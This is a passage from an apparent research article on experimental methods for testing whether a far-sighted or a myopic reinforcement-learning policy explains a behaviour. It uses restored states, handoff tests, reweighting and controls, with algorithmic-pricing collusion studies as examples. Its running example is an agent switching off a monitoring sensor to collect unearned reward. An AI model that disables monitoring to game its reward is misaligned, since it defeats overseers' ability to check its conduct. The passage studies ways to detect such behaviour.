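where $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are how often models $X$ and $Y$ show a behaviour with their own histories, and $v_{X \to Y}$ is how often $Y$ shows it after inheriting $X$'s history. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that $Y$ now matches $X$.

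*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated society. When two agents kept their own personas but swapped memories and conversation histories, each behaved much like the agent whose history it had received.

In a horizon ablation, this imitation could hide a real difference between the policies. Suppose a far-sighted agent presses the sensor button in 50% of its own transcripts and a myopic agent does so in 10% of its own. If the myopic agent presses it 40% of the time when continuing the far-sighted agent's transcripts, its shift is 0.75 and the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10. But the myopic agent might be copying the behaviour in those transcripts, so the smaller gap would not prove that most of the original difference came from the agents' situations.

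Replacing the transcript with a summary reduces the copying but can remove information the agent needs. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a small Qwen model that took over from a larger one completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full transcript and 14.7% with a summary.

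## Testing both policies on shared and replayed states

Researchers can use a saved simulation or a replayed history to put two policies in exactly the same state, even if only one of them would normally reach it. If the policies then act differently, the difference can't come from how much time each spends in different states. It could still come from a lack of training in that state, an unfamiliar history or the choice of test states, so researchers need several controls.

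| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare next actions in a common set of restored states | The policies spend their test time in different states | One policy had little practice there, or another set of states would give another answer |
| Add a task in those states that pays at once | One policy can't act properly there | It may lack a skill that only the suspected behaviour needs |
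| Let each policy continue from where either one has got to | Later choices explain a gap that earlier ones produced, or the reverse | Why the first policy went where it did |
| Train a far-sighted agent without the delayed payoff | A long horizon produces the behaviour through its effect on exploration, skill or learning speed | Chance differences between training runs |
| Train both agents from the same varied starting states | The myopic agent never practised there | The agents may still go separate ways after the start |

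### The closest published test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used the same set of states to test a far-sighted and a myopic policy that differ only in their horizon. The closest is *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a study of pricing algorithms.

In the simulation, two firms sell identical goods, and a Q-learner sets each firm's price in every period. A unit costs 1 to make, and buyers will pay up to 2. Undercutting the rival raises profit immediately, so an agent that ignores later profit should keep cutting until its price is just above cost. A patient agent may keep its price high as a delayed-payoff strategy, because it has learned that a cut starts a price war. But a high price may also come from a failure of coverage, in which the agent never learned that a cut raises immediate profit.

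The researchers compared two ways of exploring, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Some agents tried prices at random, but did so less often as training went on. Others used *optimistic initialisation*, which starts all the Q-values far too high. Each price an agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so the agent tries another.

When the agents could remember the last period's prices and explored at random, those with a low discount factor priced competitively. Patient agents earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. With optimistic initialisation, prices stayed high even at discount factors close to 0.

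Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent in a trained pair to cut its price. The patient agents that had explored at random punished the cut, but the agents with optimistic starting values and a discount factor near 0 did not. Both groups had been charging high prices, so this difference had not shown in their usual behaviour.

This test does not quite compare matched policies on shared states, because the two groups differed in how they explored as well as in their horizon, and the cuts started from the high prices that each pair of agents had reached in training. A cleaner comparison would use only agents that explored at random, with low and high discount factors, and start both groups from the same last-period prices. An agent with a one-period memory sees only the two firms' prices from the last period. With 15 possible prices for each firm, there are 225 states, so researchers could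 compare the policies in every one.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined 1,024 trained pairs of agents in all 225 states of a similar game. Every agent had a discount factor of 0.95, so the study has no myopic policy to compare, but its results matter for interpreting almost any test with forced states.

### Collecting the states

Researchers build a common set by running each policy and saving states at random moments. They add states from a third source, such as a policy that acts at random or an agent with an intermediate horizon, so that the set isn't limited to states that the two policies reach. They should fix the sampling rule before they see any results, so that they can't pick the states that show the largest gap.

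They should also report how far the policies overlap. One simple measure adds up the smaller of the two visitation shares in each state:

$$\sum_s \min\big(d_F(s),\, d_M(s)\big).$$

The overlap is 1 if the policies divide their time in the same way and 0 if they share no states. In the original control-room figures, the far-sighted policy spends 40% of its time in the room and the myopic policy 5%, so the overlap is $0.05 + 0.60 = 65\%$. However, 60 of those 65 percentage points come from the corridor, where there is no sensor button. Researchers therefore need to report overlap separately for the states where the behaviour can occur.

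The choice of states can determine the result of the comparison, even in a very small environment. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. An agent that remembers one round has only four states, one for each combination of the players' last moves, so a fixed policy is a list of four choices.

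"Always defect" defects in all four states, while "grim trigger" cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Two always-defect agents playing each other soon spend all their time in the state where both just defected. Two grim-trigger agents that begin by cooperating stay in the state where both just cooperated. If researchers compare the strategies in the mutual-defection state, both defect, so the gap between their cooperation rates is zero. In the mutual-cooperation state, the gap is 100 percentage points. If researchers weight all four states equally, the gap is 25 percentage points.

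Each of these figures is correct, so researchers should report the results for each source of states separately before combining them. Comparisons of return also depend on the choice of states. Mambelli and colleagues show that when no available policy is best in every state, the policy with the highest expected return can change with the starting states.

### Restoring a state and a policy's memory

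A simulator snapshot copies everything that affects what happens next, including positions, speeds, timers and the state of the random-number generator. If the simulator can't save its state, researchers can restart it and replay the recorded actions. Replaying works only if the same actions always lead to the same result, so chance events need the same random seed. Researchers can check either method by restoring a state twice, running the same scripted actions and comparing the results, much as Pakhomov and colleagues did with planning tasks.

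Many policies also have a memory. A recurrent network, for example, keeps a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. Copying this list from one policy to another would be meaningless, because each network learns its own way of encoding the past. Researchers can instead feed the recorded observations and actions to each policy in order, without letting it act, so that it builds its own memory of the same history. A language model needs the transcript and any files or databases that the earlier steps changed.

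Even a perfect replay may be unnatural for one of the policies. A myopic policy at the panel may have a memory of a walk through the control room that it would never have taken. Researchers can test whether this matters by restoring the same place with several histories, such as those from the far-sighted policy, random movement, and the myopic policy's own rare visits. If the myopic policy presses the sensor button 10% of the time after all three, the history probably has little effect. If the rates are 2%, 10% and 35%, no single rate describes what the policy does at the panel.

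### Reweighting recorded steps

Sometimes researchers have only records of each policy's runs and can't restore anything. They can then borrow a method from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Each recorded step gets a weight equal to the *visitation ratio* of its state:

$$w(s) = \frac{d_F(s)}{d_M(s)}.$$

Averaging the myopic policy's behaviour with these weights gives the hybrid rate from the decomposition, which combines the far-sighted policy's states with the myopic policy's choices:

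$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_M}\big[w(s)\, b_M(s)\big] = \sum_s d_F(s)\, b_M(s).$$

In the original figures, the myopic policy spends 50 of 1,000 steps in the control room and presses the sensor button five times there. Each step in the room has a weight of $0.40/0.05 = 8$, and each step in the corridor about 0.63. The reweighted rate is $5 \times 8 / 1000 = 4\%$, compared with 20% for the far-sighted policy. One more or one fewer press would change the estimate by 0.8 percentage points.

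If the myopic policy instead spends only 2 of its 1,000 steps in the room, each of those steps has a weight of 200, so the estimate is 0%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether the policy pressed the button in neither, one or both. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted steps that would be as informative. It falls from 279 with 50 steps in the room to 12 with two.

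Capping each weight at 20 would make the estimate vary less, but the room would then receive about 6% of the total weight instead of 40%. If the myopic policy never enters the room, no choice of weights can make up for the missing data.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) explains why it is better to weight states than whole runs. A run's weight is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities at each step, and this product can become enormous. The paper illustrates the difference with two symmetric policies that visit all states equally often. For instance, one policy on a circular track might move clockwise 60% of the time and the other policy 40% of the time. Both spend the same time in each part of the track, so every visitation ratio is 1, but a run of 20 clockwise moves would have a weight of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

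Researchers can estimate the overall result of the myopic policy's choices in the far-sighted policy's states by reweighting states alone. To estimate the result of the far-sighted policy's choices from the myopic policy's records, they must also weight the actions. This requires the myopic policy to sometimes take every action that the far-sighted policy might take, which Mambelli and colleagues also assume.

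### Comparing next actions

Once both policies are in the same state, researchers can compare the probabilities they assign to each action. They should do this before comparing whole runs, because as soon as the policies choose differently, they are likely to be in different states again. At the panel, comparing the action probabilities would give the 40-point gap from the original figures.

A strategy spread over many steps may be barely visible in single actions. Suppose reaching and disabling the sensor takes 20 correct moves in a row. If the far-sighted policy makes each move with probability 0.95 and the myopic policy with probability 0.90, the policies differ by at most 5 percentage points in any state. Yet the far-sighted policy completes the sequence in 36% of runs and the myopic policy in 12%.

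Researchers can also measure the effect of a single action. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) describes a training procedure that runs a policy once, returns to one step, changes the action and lets a policy finish the run. The difference between the two results shows how good the changed action was in that context. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) similarly uses score gains from a shared game state to train an agent to choose actions.

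In the control room, researchers could restore one state twice, press the sensor button in one copy and a harmless button in the other, and let the same policy finish both runs. The measured value of pressing the sensor button will depend on which policy finishes. The far-sighted policy may go on to collect the unearned reward, while the myopic policy may walk back to the corridor and gain nothing. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) warns that finishing with a reference policy that is not optimal can hide errors that build up over several steps. It is safer to run the comparison with both policies.

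Testing only single actions can miss profitable longer plans, as it did with the pricing agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to undercut its rival for one period and then return to its usual policy. In 92% of pairs, the rival's reaction caused later losses that outweighed the immediate gain. But when they calculated the best plan of any length against the same frozen rival, it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, so the rival's reaction did not protect the high price against longer plans.

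### What a reaction to a forced state shows

A policy's reaction to a forced state may look purposeful even though almost any disturbance would have produced it. After the forced price cut, the rival also lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices later returned to their earlier pattern. Economists have often read this sequence as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

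Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced agents to raise their prices, and in 960 pairs the rival responded with a price cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price increases. The reaction is therefore not specific to price cuts. This does not rule out a punishment strategy, because grim trigger also punishes a price rise, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

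The return to high prices is even less specific. In 914 pairs, the agents ended up in the same pattern whichever of the 225 states they started from. Even untrained pairs with random Q-values returned exactly to their earlier price in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned faster, after about 5 steps instead of 14. Training had an effect, but much of the return would have happened without it.

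Finally, the researchers paired agents from different training runs. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The agents' behaviour depended on the partner they had trained with, and a new partner led them into states where they had little training.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives a reason not to dismiss punishment strategies altogether. He trained newer actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together and can set any price in a range. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period price changes unprofitable, though a longer plan might still have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only Q-learners with lookup tables in one pricing game.

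The same checks are possible in the control room. If a far-sighted policy goes to the storeroom after researchers force it to switch off the sensor, they should also test it by forcing it to press a harmless button instead. If it still goes to the storeroom, the trip is not a response to switching off the sensor. Running an untrained network in the same states would show how often the behaviour appears by chance.

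### A task that pays at once

A policy that rarely presses the sensor button may be unable to press any button reliably. To check, researchers can place a lamp beside each of the nine harmless buttons, light one lamp at random and give a reward of 1 for pressing the button beside it. A policy that presses buttons at random will succeed about 10% of the time. If the myopic policy presses the right button in 95% of trials from the same restored states, an inability to use the panel can't explain why it rarely presses the sensor button.

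Both agents must know the task before the test. Researchers could teach it at a second panel in the corridor, where both agents spend time, and then test it in the control room. Teaching it in the control room would draw the myopic agent there for the immediate reward. That would improve its coverage, but the result would no longer apply to a myopic agent with ordinary training.

Researchers should run the sensor test with the lamps off, because a lit lamp gives both policies a reason to ignore the sensor. To keep the myopic policy's choice from being arbitrary, they can give both agents a reward of 0.1 in training for pressing any harmless button. Pressing the sensor button then earns the least immediate reward, so a competent myopic policy should almost never press it. A rate near 10% would suggest that it presses buttons at random.

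This change also makes the far-sighted policy's behaviour easier to interpret. If the policy passes the lamp task and still presses the sensor button, it gives up 0.1 in immediate reward, so a later reward becomes a more plausible reason for the press.

The lamp task doesn't cover every skill the behaviour may need. If an agent first has to fetch a key from a drawer, the myopic policy might press buttons well but still be unable to reach the sensor. A second task could give an immediate reward for opening the drawer. The far-sighted policy needs a similar check in the corridor.

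### The four-way handoff test

In a handoff test, one policy controls the run up to a chosen step and a second policy continues from there. Two policies give four combinations, because the same policy can fill both roles. The researchers save the state at the handoff, rebuild the second policy's memory from the recorded history, and count how often the run ends with the sensor off. The two sets of results below are invented.

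| Who drives, then who continues | Result that points to the states reached | Result that points to choices made there |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, far-sighted | 60% | 60% |
| Far-sighted, myopic | 55% | 12% |
| Myopic, far-sighted | 10% | 50% |
| Myopic, myopic | 8% | 8% |

In the first set, the state the run has reached by the handoff accounts for most of the gap. Replacing the far-sighted driver with the myopic one lowers the rate by 50 points if the far-sighted policy continues and by 47 if the myopic policy does, while replacing the policy that continues changes it by only 5 or 2 points. In the second set, most of the gap comes from choices made after the handoff. Replacing the policy that continues lowers the rate by 48 or 42 points, and replacing the driver lowers it by 10 or 4.

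The far-sighted policy may have reached the panel as part of a strategy, so the first result does not rule one out. Researchers should also test the earlier steering choices on shared states. They can put both policies in the corridor near the door, with the same history, and compare how likely each is to go in.

Researchers can also move the handoff earlier. If the rate is 12% when the myopic policy takes over at step 5 and 50% when it takes over at step 10, the decisive choices lie between those steps. The researchers then know which states to restore when they compare the policies' next actions.

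*Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* compares combinations of *roll-in* and *roll-out* policies for training. The roll-in policy leads to a state, and the roll-out policy, which can be the same one, completes the run from there. The paper uses a reference policy and the policy being trained, not policies with different horizons, but the design is the same.

Detecting a small difference takes many runs. With 200 independent runs for each combination, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 55% is about 4.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Using the same saved states and random seeds for both continuing policies usually makes the comparison more precise.

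Unfamiliar states can also lower the rate, as they did for the relay robots. A second far-sighted policy, trained with another seed, should therefore continue from the first one's states as a baseline. If its rate is 15%, the myopic policy's 12% is no longer good evidence that the horizon has an effect. The first far-sighted policy should also continue its own run from saved and restored states. If this alone lowers its rate, the restoration is faulty.

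### Training without the delayed payoff

All these tests compare agents with different horizons, and the horizon affects more than the incentive under study. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues varied the discount factor of their pricing agents and measured profit on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (full monopoly). Average profit fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor fell to 0.35, but rose slightly when the discount factor fell further.

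They think this happened because a lower discount factor also speeds up learning. In a settled state, new information has a relative weight of about $\alpha(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. At their learning rate of 0.15, this weight is 20 times as large for $\gamma = 0$ (0.15) as for $\gamma = 0.95$ (0.0075).

A *payoff-removed control* avoids this problem by keeping the long horizon and removing the suspected incentive. In the control room, researchers train another far-sighted agent in the same way, except that switching off the sensor never leads to extra reward, while the honest jobs still earn reward later. If this agent presses the sensor button as often as the original, the later reward from switching off the sensor can't be the reason.

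How often an agent visits the room can change separately from how often it presses the sensor button there. The original far-sighted policy spends 40% of its time in the room and presses the button during 50% of that time. If the new agent spends 38% of its time there and presses during 10% of that time, the original probably visited for the honest jobs but pressed for the later payoff. If the new agent's time in the room falls to 12%, the original probably went there partly for the sensor.

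Removing the extra reward also reduces the total reward available, which could itself make the storeroom less attractive. To control for this, researchers can train another agent that receives the same extra reward on average, but at random times in the storeroom, whether the sensor is on or off. This agent still gets the extra reward there, but pressing the button doesn't increase it. Researchers need several training runs for each kind of agent.

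Calvano and colleagues ran something close to this control in 2020, with agents that had no memory of past prices. Such agents can't punish a rival's price cut, so neither has a later price war to avoid. Their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone would produce. The result supports the view that the original agents' high prices depended on reactions to past prices. However, removing memory also leaves each agent with 15 Q-values to learn instead of 3,375, so it updates each one much more often.

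### Matching practice in training

If the competence check shows that the myopic policy can't act well at the panel, researchers have to retrain both agents. They can start both agents' episodes from the same randomly drawn states, including some in the control room, or use one exploration policy to choose the starting states for both. From there, each agent acts for itself and learns from its own data, which avoids the poor results of passive learners.

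Starting both agents in the room equally often does not guarantee them equal practice there. If the myopic agent leaves after 2 steps and the far-sighted agent stays for 16, then 1,000 starts give them 2,000 and 16,000 steps of experience. Ending these episodes after two steps would equalise the counts, but might remove the later payoff from the far-sighted agent's experience. Giving the myopic agent extra starts is a better solution. Researchers should record how long each agent spends in the room, and how often and how recently it tries each button.

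The new starting states can also teach the far-sighted agent about a sensor it would never have found in ordinary training. The pair with matched starts shows the effect of the horizon when both agents have had practice, so researchers should also keep the original pair to see what happens under ordinary training.

The pricing studies suggest that how agents explore can affect the prices they reach. In Calvano and colleagues' 2023 experiments, changing how myopic agents explored was enough to bring high prices down to competitive levels. Abada and Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that apparent collusion can come from imperfect exploration. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists a low exploration rate among the conditions that earlier work had linked to high prices among agents without memory. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes high prices,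 even among myopic agents, to agents experimenting at the same time and being slow to change what they have learned.

A myopic baseline with poor exploration could therefore hide a far-sighted agent's strategy, as the cooperating Q-learner described earlier could.

Coverage can matter just as much for far-sighted agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training length fixed and increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, which spread the same amount of exploration over many more states. The discount factor stayed the same, but the average price fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on the scale from competitive to monopoly pricing.
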